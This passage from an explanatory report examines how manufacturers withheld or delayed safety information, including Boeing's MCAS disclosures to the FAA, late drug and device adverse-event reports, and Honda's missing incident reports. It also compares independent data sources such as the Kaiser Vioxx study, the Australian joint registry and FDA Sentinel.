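According to the Department of Justice statement, Forkner then asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside the wind-up turn. When an employee of the Group asked Forkner about the simulator session, he did not mention what he had learned. Two days after the session, the Group sent Boeing a draft of its report, and Boeing's comments included a request from Forkner to delete a reference to MCAS. He repeated the request in a January 2017 e-mail, reminding the Group that they had agreed to leave MCAS out "since it's way outside the normal operating envelope". The Department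 of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), which charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, cites that e-mail as one of the acts that furthered the conspiracy. The Group's report, published in July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals that U.S. airlines gave their pilots did not mention it either.

The statement of facts attributes the silence to fear of losing the Level B training decision. Five days before the simulator session, Forkner had written that telling regulators about a different flight-control change would be "a huge threat" to that decision.

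Boeing's admission is strong evidence against the company but weaker against Forkner, who never agreed to it. A company may accept a prosecutor's account to avoid a trial, and the agreement barred Boeing from publicly contradicting the account it had accepted. Before signing, Boeing had called the November 2016 incident a simulator glitch.

### Company employees acting for the FAA

A Boeing authorized representative, an employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf, approved a plan that affected how much attention the agency gave to MCAS.

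In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the software. They warned in the minutes that stressing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only within the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser. An authorized representative agreed to this when they asked.

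Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. In its report, the committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence, that MCAS was technically part of speed trim, and that no senior officials attended the meeting. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the minutes are Boeing's own, and the inspector general also found that presenting MCAS as a modification of speed trim led the FAA to review it less closely.

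A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process was weak because it did not ensure that Boeing's authorized representatives were independent enough. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS. FAA engineers therefore relied on Boeing's view of what mattered when deciding what to examine closely.

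Delegation explains less about why the Group was misinformed. The Group made the training decision itself but depended on Forkner's team for the facts. FAA flight-test staff could also have told the Group about the wider range.

### Between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It warned that the stabiliser could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilot stopped it. It instructed pilots to follow an existing checklist and switch off electrical power to the stabiliser. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, and neither did an emergency order the FAA issued the next day. Boeing named the software in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

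The advised procedure had saved a flight the day before the crash, when the same Lion Air aircraft suffered the same fault and a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use those switches. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. But pilots have to recognise a fault before they can choose the right checklist, and the crew on the crash flight faced several other alarms at once. At a meeting with Boeing on 27 November, a representative of American Airlines pilots said of that crew, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

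Boeing's bulletin also listed a cockpit alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, with the condition "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The alert was supposed to work on every MAX, but it worked on fewer than 20 percent of them, those whose buyers had paid for a separate display. The wording shows that Boeing knew this by then, but the bulletin did not say that the alert was broken on the rest. A working alert would have pointed pilots to the sensors, though it would not have told them what MCAS was doing.

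*Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), by relatives of people who died in the crashes, describes what executives knew in these months, drawing partly on a 2022 order by the US securities regulator. By about 15 November, a Boeing review board had classed mistaken MCAS activation as an "airplane safety issue", and engineers were redesigning the software. Early drafts of a press release mentioned the redesign, but the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, suggested removing the mention, and the version published on 27 November did not refer to MCAS. It highlighted signs of pilot error and poor maintenance from the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report, and called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing had shown drafts to the FAA and the US accident investigation agency. A senior official at the agency later complained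 that the release's choice of facts led readers to Boeing's conclusion.

The Group learned of the wider range only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing later admitted that Forkner's former deputy and successor then misled the Group by saying that he had not known about it either. In January 2019 the deputy head of the Boeing organisation that carries out certification work for the FAA wrote to the Group that the reasons for leaving MCAS out of training were still valid.

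The FAA also estimated the risk of further accidents and let the MAX keep flying until three days after the second crash. The House committee discussed this decision under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its usual risk assessment process.

An estimate like this depends heavily on how often pilots fail to recover. Suppose MCAS misfires on ten flights. If one crew in 100 loses control, the expected number of crashes is 0.1, but if one crew in two does, it is five. Ryan and colleagues point out that by then MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights, one of which had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they gave the FAA a reason to question optimistic assumptions about how often pilots would recover. The ten-second simulator test was also relevant,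 but Boeing still had not shared it with the FAA.

### The pilot's trial

Forkner is the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The trial lasted less than four days and the jury deliberated for less than two hours.

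Mark Forkner had faced four counts of wire fraud for allegedly deceiving the FAA and, through it, two airlines buying the MAX. According to his lawyers' slides, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (Gerger Hennessy Martin, 2022), the judge had already dismissed two counts of making false statements about an aircraft part because MCAS did not meet the legal definition of a part. Boeing had agreed in its statement of facts that MCAS met that definition.

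The verdict depended on whether Forkner knew that MCAS had been changed to work at low speed. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes the evidence. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner had phoned him after the simulator session and that he had confirmed the change to Forkner. Forkner's lawyers replied that no e-mail, text or memo recorded such a call. They also had documents showing that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's team an old description of MCAS that omitted the wider range. A Boeing test pilot, the only defence witness, said that Forkner had reported a simulator malfunction in November 2016, and that MCAS could not have activated on a real aircraft in the conditions he was simulating. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that he had lied. She said he had never told her about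 the change and had repeatedly said that pilots would not encounter MCAS.

Some FAA employees told the Department of Justice that its statements about the case against Forkner contained "many errors in fact" and that he was a "scapegoat", according to Levin's *FAA: Boeing pilot charged in 737 Max crash is a 'scapegoat'*. An FAA test pilot prepared a presentation that blamed the crashes on poor engineering, which was not Forkner's job. Forkner's lawyers blamed former colleagues for keeping the change from him, and told the jury that it was Boeing's directors who had pushed for less training, Courthouse News reported.

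The defence also argued that the FAA knew of the change and that the change was immaterial. The FAA's flight-test staff did know, but they did not set pilot training. The claim that the change was immaterial is doubtful, because the Group had agreed to leave MCAS out on the understanding that pilots would never encounter it in normal flight. The jury did not have to decide whether the Group would have required simulator training if it had known, or whether that training would have prevented the crashes.

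### Four accounts of who withheld what

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots hid the wider operating range of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, while other employees disclosed it elsewhere in the FAA. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve the charge, mostly as compensation to airlines. The department said in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

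If Forkner's defence is right, the information never properly reached him, and he gave the Group an outdated description in good faith. Boeing would still have had the facts and failed to pass them on, possibly without any employee deciding to deceive the Group. The acquittal is consistent with this defence but does not prove it, because reasonable doubt about what he knew was enough to acquit him.

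The FAA employees who defended Forkner thought the main failure was in the engineering and that the focus on training missed it. If they were right, the most important evidence was Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, which the FAA did not fully understand until after the first crash. Engineers rather than technical pilots produced those assessments, and more candour from Forkner would not have fixed the system's reliance on a single sensor.

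Ryan and colleagues consider the admitted facts far too narrow. They date the conspiracy from the naming meeting in May 2013 instead of November 2016, and argue that Muilenburg joined it or at least chose not to look into it. They also argue that an honest account would have led to simulator training and prevented both crashes. Their filing is advocacy, and no court has found that Muilenburg took part in a conspiracy. A judge did rule in October 2022 that the conspiracy Boeing admitted had directly harmed the families. After the Lion Air crash, executives knew of a safety issue that Boeing's press release left out, which supports part of the filing's case. This is weaker evidence of what those executives knew while the FAA was certifying the aircraft.

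According to all four accounts, the FAA also failed to pass on what some of its staff knew. The inspector general's 2021 audit recommended written procedures for the Group's part in certification, including formal records of what it approves. The FAA accepted the recommendation, but the inspector general still listed it as open in mid-2026.

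## How often manufacturers report late or not at all

The Vioxx, Guidant, Takata and Boeing cases became famous because people died, so they can't show how often manufacturers fail to report. For drugs and medical devices, researchers have measured part of the problem by comparing the date the company learned of each reported event with the date the FDA received the company's report.

### Drug makers' 15-day reports

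In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) studied 1,613,079 initial reports from January 2004 to June 2014 that drug companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days. They counted a report as late if the FDA received it more than 15 days after the company got the information.

Companies met the deadline for about 90 percent of reports. According to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015), the other 9.94 percent, or 160,383 reports, were late. Just over half of the late reports arrived within 90 days, but 2.19 percent of all reports took between 91 and 180 days and 2.47 percent took longer.

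Companies were late with 11.75 percent of reports involving a death, compared with 9.29 percent of other reports. The difference remained after researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex, weight and number of other drugs, who had told the company, and whether the report was on paper, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. The gap was modest overall but proportionally wider among long delays. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, says that almost 6 percent of death reports took more than 90 days, compared with 4 percent of the others.

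Ma and colleagues suggested that companies might spend extra time verifying a death. The rules do not allow for that, because a company is supposed to report what it has and send the results of its investigation in a follow-up report. China separates the two steps more sharply, requiring a preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a medicine may have caused and the full report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

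Ma and colleagues had to rely on the date each company gave for receiving the information. A company could make a late report appear on time by entering a later date, or avoid the deadline by classifying a serious reaction as minor. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices, which is why the researchers thought their figure was probably too low.

### Device makers' 30-day reports

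Ten years later, Karaca-Mandic took part in a similar study of medical devices, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025). It examined 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA's public device database between September 2019 and December 2022. It counted a report as late if the FDA received it more than 30 days after the date the manufacturer gave for learning of the event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the totals.

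| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, and several news outlets wrote that nearly a third were late. Both figures count every report in the last row as late. Some of these reports had no date, and others had dates implying that the FDA received the report before the manufacturer knew of the event. The paper described them more cautiously as "not demonstrably submitted" on time, as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). The true share of late reports is between 13.5 percent, if all the reports in that row were on time, and 29 percent,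 if none were. Among reports with usable dates, it was 16 percent.

Unlike drug companies, device makers do not seem to have reported deaths more slowly than other events. About 7 percent of death reports (1,004), 13 percent of injury reports (198,051) and 14 percent of malfunction reports (401,442) were late. The undated reports could change that order, and companies often file a death as an injury or a malfunction. But reports on riskier devices were late more often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those on the highest-risk class were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those on the lowest.

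Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent) together sent 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025). If those three companies had sent every report on time, the share of reports known to be late would have fallen from 13.5 percent to about 6 percent. Thirteen devices, out of more than 88,000, accounted for half of the late reports.

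A company with a million reports can top the list of late ones even if it is only occasionally late, so the list doesn't show that the other 3,025 manufacturers were punctual. Medical Device Network reports that the average late rate per manufacturer was 23.4 percent, well above the overall rate. Because that average gives a company with ten reports the same weight as one with a million, companies that file few reports must often be late too.

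Everhart and colleagues could not check whether manufacturers met the five-day deadline for the most urgent events, because the database does not mark which reports were subject to it. They therefore counted a report due in five days as on time even if it arrived on day 20. They also could not tell whether a late report had led to an injury that a prompt one would have prevented.

### Slow paperwork or concealment

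A Becton Dickinson spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review of its service records, not from customer complaints it had delayed passing on. The company had reviewed 2 million records dating back to 2018 after an inspection in March 2020. The reports were still late, because what a repair technician knows counts as the company's knowledge. But the spokesman's account suggests that up to a quarter of all the late reports in the study came from one company reviewing its old records. A competitor that never checked its service records would have appeared more punctual in the study.

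Late reports often arrived in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of all the late reports. Its maker sent other reports about the device on time throughout, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The company may have held them back until it had to act. It may equally have searched its old complaints only when it was investigating the fault, and then recognised events that had looked trivial on their own. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said that manufacturers might be holding back information, but "maybe not in a nefarious way".

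Unclear reporting criteria can also make reports late. Staff may honestly judge that one stopped pump does not meet the FDA's criteria, then change their minds after a third pump stops, when the report on the first is already months late. A missing date is just as ambiguous, because a clerk may have skipped the box or a manager may have left it blank to hide a delay.

If companies were delaying reports mainly to protect sales, the most damaging reports should be the most delayed. The drug figures fit that prediction weakly, and the device figures for deaths do not fit it at all. Late reports on high-risk devices do fit, although complicated implants may also take longer to investigate. Neither study included companies' internal e-mails or complaint files, where evidence of intent would be. In Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic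 said that long investigations explained some delays and that deliberate withholding to protect profits was "one extreme".

### Reports that stayed out of the public database

Until 2019, millions of device reports reached the FDA without appearing individually in its public database. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, manufacturers could ask for an exemption that let them send quarterly summaries of well-known problems with a device instead of separate reports. The exemptions did not cover deaths. The FDA granted 108 exemptions between 1997 and June 2019, and companies used them to file more than six million reports, according to MedTech Dive.

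The FDA wanted its staff to spend less time on risks they already understood. That is sensible for the agency, but a surgeon choosing between two products needs to know how common a familiar problem is. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, the investigation that drew attention to the programme, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported through it since 2016. It describes how Douglas Kwazneski, a Florida surgeon, surveyed leading surgeons after seeing a surgical stapler malfunction. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The FDA later counted over 56,000 reports of stapler malfunctions from 2011 to 2018, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*, though some stapler reports involved user error.

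The FDA said that it began winding down the programme in mid-2017 and that nearly all the summary data since then were already public, according to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*. But figures the agency gave KFF Health News show that it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018. Both statements could be true if one public entry stood for many incidents, in which case anyone counting entries would have badly underestimated the injuries. In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and published the old reports in a separate archive.

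Manufacturers with an exemption were following the rules, and the FDA had their data. Doctors and patients did not have it, as in the Guidant case, but here the FDA had agreed to the arrangement. Everhart and colleagues' data begin three months after the programme ended, so the programme does not distort their results, but it does affect any injury count for earlier years that relies on the public database alone.

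### Why a missing report is harder to count

Suppose that in one year a pump maker learns of 100 failures it must report. It reports 80 within 30 days, another 10 several months late, and the last 10 never. A researcher who downloads the FDA's data finds 90 reports and calculates from their dates that 11 percent were late. The data don't include the other 10 failures. If the company had also never reported the 10 late ones, the researcher would find 80 reports, all on time, and might cite the company as a model for others.

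To estimate how many failures a company didn't report, a researcher needs a second list to compare with the FDA's data. Suppose the FDA has 90 reports from the company, and hospitals have their own records of 40 failures, 36 of which match one of those reports. The company then seems to have reported 90 percent of failures, so the researcher can estimate the true total as 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100. This works only if the company was as likely to report the failures on the hospitals' list as any others. Hospitals probably keep better records of severe cases, and if the company also reports those more reliably, the estimate of missing reports will be too low.

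There are few other lists of adverse events to check manufacturers' reports against. Manufacturers supply more than 95 percent of the reports in the device database. For drugs, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 came to the FDA directly. Outsiders also cannot distinguish a report that a company has not yet sent from one that does not exist. Before Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021, it had accumulated thousands of reports without notifying the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica. Studies of report dates could not have counted those reports while Philips still held them.

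Dates also don't show whether a punctual report is complete. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* found that manufacturers usually closed their investigations by the date they had set themselves. But they stated whether they knew of similar incidents in only about 56 percent of the reports, and a regulator looking for a pattern needs that information most.

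### Honda's 1,729 missing incidents

Honda failed to tell NHTSA about 1,729 incidents involving deaths or injuries between 2003 and 2014. It reported 1,144 over the same period, so it left out about 60 percent of the incidents that early-warning rules required it to report.

Honda gave NHTSA a spreadsheet for the agency's review of Takata airbags. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees noticed that it listed about half a dozen deaths and injuries they could not find in Honda's quarterly filings, and they called the company to ask why. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) describes what Honda's staff then discovered and what they missed.

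The rules require a car company to report written claims but not ones it receives only by telephone. Honda's lawyers kept both in one system, which had a field for the date a written claim arrived. A computer program collected the claims for NHTSA and skipped any file where that field was empty. Often staff opened a file when a customer telephoned, then did not fill in the date when a letter followed weeks later. They did not know that the program depended on the date, and the 2007 and 2011 manuals did not include this information.

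The program also dropped claims because of how staff had coded them. Honda used hundreds of codes for alleged faults, and someone had to match each to one of about 20 categories on NHTSA's list. "Lack of anti-lock brakes" had a match, but the general code "brakes" did not, so a claim filed only under "brakes" was not reported to NHTSA.

After NHTSA's call, Honda told staff to enter every injury claim as a written one. The instruction covered only claims from 1 January 2012 onward, so the earlier gaps remained, and nobody spotted the coding problem. Honda commissioned Klein's audit in September 2014, and NHTSA opened a formal inquiry the next month. According to Fortune's *Honda admits under-reporting serious U.S. accidents since 2003* (2014), the missing incidents included eight Takata inflator ruptures that killed one person and injured seven, although Honda had later given NHTSA the details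 in recall notices.

Klein blamed poor communication between Honda's lawyers, programmers and regulatory staff. His law firm already worked for Honda, and he found no records from when the company set up the system. Still, his account is believable, because a program that drops claims with empty boxes will drop harmless ones as readily as embarrassing ones, which makes it a poor way to hide particular claims.

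But those errors explain only 431 of the 1,729 incidents. Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes the other 1,298 to how the company read the words "received by a manufacturer" in the rule on notices of a death or injury. If a customer telephoned about a crash and a Honda investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not report the incident, reasoning that it had fetched the document rather than received it. The wording leaves some room for that reading, but it allowed Honda to investigate an injury and hold a document that named the car as the cause without telling NHTSA.

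In a December 2014 settlement with NHTSA, Honda accepted that its reading was wrong and admitted that it had also left out several kinds of warranty claim since 2003, but it did not admit to hiding anything deliberately. It agreed to pay $70 million and to report the missing incidents, some more than ten years late, so that NHTSA could examine them for defects.

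## Sources of safety data outside the manufacturer's control

NHTSA discovered Honda's missing reports by comparing two lists that Honda had supplied. A regulator has a much better check when the second list comes from somebody else. A data source is independent if the manufacturer does not control the collection, custody, analysis or publication of the data. A company that collects the data may never record an event, one that has custody can refuse access, one that does the analysis can choose a method that favors its product, and one that controls publication can keep the result to itself. Merck controlled all four for its Alzheimer's trials, which is why it took lawsuits to bring out the internal count of deaths.

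### A health plan's records on Vioxx

After VIGOR appeared in November 2000, David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, turned to Kaiser Permanente to find out how dangerous Vioxx was in ordinary use. The health plan covered more than six million people in California and already kept computer files of their prescriptions, hospital admissions and laboratory tests. It obtained causes of death from the state.

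Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, studied 1,394,764 members who had filled a prescription for Vioxx or a similar painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 were hospitalized with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers matched each of them with about four members of the same age, sex and region, and compared what everyone was taking on the day of the event.

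The odds of a heart attack or sudden death were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on its main rival, celecoxib (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). At doses above 25 mg a day they were 3.58 times as high, although only ten of the patients who had heart events were taking that much. At lower doses the ratio was 1.47, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Naproxen showed no sign of protecting the heart, which undermined Merck's explanation of the VIGOR results.

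Independent researchers also have to choose how to analyze their data. Compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers at least two months earlier, Vioxx users had an odds ratio of only 1.34, which chance could explain. The ratio was higher when Vioxx users were compared with celecoxib users, partly because celecoxib users had slightly fewer heart attacks than people who had stopped. But Graham and his co-authors published both comparisons, so readers could judge the results of each.

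### The dispute over its release

In August 2004 Graham prepared a poster for a conference in France, concluding that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. Graham (2004) told the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that FDA managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him presenting the work. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested the change because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. A manager called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

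Merck did not control the study, but Graham needed permission to publish it from the FDA, which had approved Vioxx. By the time he testified, a journal had accepted the paper but the FDA had not cleared it. The agency had posted a memo about the study on 2 November, after the Wall Street Journal printed parts of the findings, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. David Campen, Graham's co-author at Kaiser, said that FDA e-mails were "really an effort to delay publication". The FDA gave permission in January 2005, and the Lancet published the paper that month, almost four months after Vioxx left the market.

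The FDA had some reason for caution, because the researchers had to correct how they had applied their enrolment rules in the version it posted. Its best-known criticism, however, was of Graham's estimates of the national toll. KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published* quotes a senior official, Steven Galson, as saying that these estimates "constitute junk science". Graham had told the Senate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, a range he derived from the risks in two Merck trials, not from the Kaiser data. The memo, which used the Kaiser results, had put the number at about 28,000.

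### A trial register that a lawsuit opened

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for allegedly withholding unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. His evidence included a leaked company memo. GSK, which had announced its own trial register in June, settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the Paxil data in other ways and was settling to avoid litigation costs.

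The register opened with 65 trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug unrelated to the lawsuit, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who had questioned the naproxen theory on the FDA's Vioxx panel, used the register to look for heart attacks. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, including 35 found in the register, 26 of which had never appeared in a journal.

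Nissen and Wolski found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher on rosiglitazone than on other treatments or placebo, with a confidence interval from 3 to 98 percent. They compared the groups within each trial before combining the results, because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One trial that followed people for about four years put twice as many in the comparison group as on rosiglitazone, which added heart attacks to the comparison total because those patients had more time to have one. Without the within-trial comparison, the rates look similar, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 percent) and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups (0.59 percent).

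GSK said that it "strongly disagrees with the conclusions", which it thought rested on incomplete evidence, MDedge reported. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that they had only summaries, which did not define a heart attack or show when each one happened. They asked GSK to give the patient records to an outside academic centre. GSK had collected the data and still held these records, so the register was independent of the company only in analysis and publication.

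The paper still had a large effect. In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart problems, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this drug class. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug, and the FDA began restricting it to patients in a special programme.

### The Australian joint registry and the ASR hip

Australia's surgeons run a national registry of hip and knee replacements, and the AOA National Joint Replacement Registry's *Annual Report 2008* (2008) says that the government funds it. Hospital staff fill in a form in the operating theatre whenever a surgeon implants an artificial joint or replaces a failed one (a revision). The registry links each revision to the original implant and checks its forms against state hospital records. Participation is voluntary, and almost all surgeons take part.

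DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling two versions of its ASR hip in Australia in 2003 and 2004. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thighbone, and the total hip replaced it. Both had metal surfaces that moved against each other. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), written by the director of Australia's joint replacement registry, gives the chronology. The registry first raised concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. In 2007 it listed that version as an outlier because surgeons were revising it at more than twice the rate of all other resurfacing implants combined. It listed the total hip as an outlier in 2008. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010, after further data from a British registry. By then about 93,000 people had received one. Within six years of the operation,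 Australian surgeons had revised 13.6 percent of the total hips and 11.1 percent of the resurfacings.

The registry acted faster than the regulator. Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, says that the registry first notified the Therapeutic Goods Administration in September 2007. The agency's expert advisers thought the operation might simply be difficult and recommended more training for surgeons. They did not review the registry's new data until May 2008. The registry reported the total hip in September 2008, but the advisers did not meet again until December 2009. One patient who gave evidence had received a resurfacing implant in November 2008, fourteen months after the first notification.

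In 2008, before the recall, DePuy told the regulator that the revision rate for the resurfacing version was unacceptable, and it stopped supplying surgeons who had not taken the training. Sales then fell sharply. *Joint issues*, an article on surgeons' conflicts of interest, is more critical, describing a "protracted campaign denying that there were problems".

A registry of operations does not count a painful hip implant that the surgeon leaves in place, and registry data could not show why the ASR was failing. In 2006 the resurfacing version was already failing more often than usual, but it had not reached the threshold of twice the normal rate, which the senators thought looked "somewhat arbitrary". The registry also had no formal process at the time for notifying the regulator.

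### Volkswagen on the road

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for road tests of diesel cars, hoping to show European regulators that diesels could meet strict American emissions limits in everyday driving. It did not suspect fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable gas analysers in three cars and drove them around California, also taking one to Seattle and back (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

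In road tests, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which ruled out the instruments and the roads as the cause of the high readings. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

The researchers had no access to the software and could not say why the results differed. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for an update, but state regulators kept testing and still found high emissions. Regulators threatened to withhold approval for the company's 2016 diesels before it admitted, in September 2015, that its software detected the official test. The admission came sixteen months after the university's report. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

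Volkswagen controlled none of the four points. The university team could measure the pollution without the company's help because it comes out of the exhaust pipe and anyone can obtain a car.

### Sentinel

The Kaiser study took nearly three years. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a standing system that could answer such questions faster, and the agency created Sentinel. Participating insurers and hospital groups convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, such as whether one blood thinner causes more bleeding than another, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to each organisation. The organisations run it and send back mainly counts and summary tables, which the centre combines. This protects patients' privacy, and manufacturers have no role in the process.

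One early success involved RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014) used the system to estimate that the vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, per 100,000 first doses. Individual doctors would have struggled to notice a risk that small.

*Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System* (Maro, Nguyen et al., 2023) covers 2016 to 2021. The FDA used Sentinel to examine 133 safety concerns and reached a regulatory decision on 54 of them. It also decided 197 times that Sentinel was inadequate for the question, most often for harm to unborn children, followed by cancer and death. Sentinel did best with blood clots, which insurers' records identify reliably.

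Sentinel would probably have been well suited to detecting the heart attacks that Vioxx caused, but less suited to detecting the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. When Sentinel's data are not enough to answer a safety question, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a study, in which case the company again controls the evidence.

### Court files, records requests and whistleblowers

None of these databases can show what a company's managers knew. That evidence usually emerges through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. It comes late because somebody must first be hurt, find a lawyer and keep the case going long enough to obtain the documents. The Merck statistician's memo, for example, took seven years to reach the medical literature.

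Many documents from lawsuits never become public. Courts often order that files exchanged by the parties be kept confidential, and a settlement can require the injured person's lawyers to return the files and say nothing. Both sides may want this, since the company avoids publicity and the injured person may get more money for agreeing. Confidentiality also protects medical records and real trade secrets, and without it companies would probably fight harder over every document. But people who still use the product may not learn about its risks. A judge can unseal documents, as happened with Guidant's unsent warning letter.

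Lawyers may also choose not to tell regulators what they know. In 2001 The New York Times reported that injury lawyers had noticed a pattern of Firestone tyre failures by 1996 but had not told NHTSA for four years, partly because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It does not cover files that only the company has, and it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The New York Times obtained Guidant's yearly failure counts through the act, but only three months after the recall.

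A whistleblower can act sooner and can tell investigators which files to ask for, as Ranbaxy's did. But one employee usually sees only part of the record and may misread it. Speaking out can also put the whistleblower's job and reputation at risk. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that Graham feared losing his job and sought help from a group that defends whistleblowers. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* reports that a senator later asked for an investigation into whether FDA officials had made anonymous calls questioning Graham's competence.

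The table gives each source one point for each stage that the manufacturer does not control.

| Source | Who collects | Who has custody | Who analyses | Who can publish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser study | Health plan | Health plan | FDA, Kaiser and university researchers | The researchers, with FDA clearance | 4 |
| GSK's trial register | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Anyone, from summaries | Anyone | 2 |
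| Australian joint registry | Hospitals | Surgeons' association | Registry | Registry | 4 |
| Volkswagen road tests | University | University | University | University | 4 |
| Sentinel | Insurers and hospitals | Insurers and hospitals | FDA and its contractors | FDA and its contractors | 4 |
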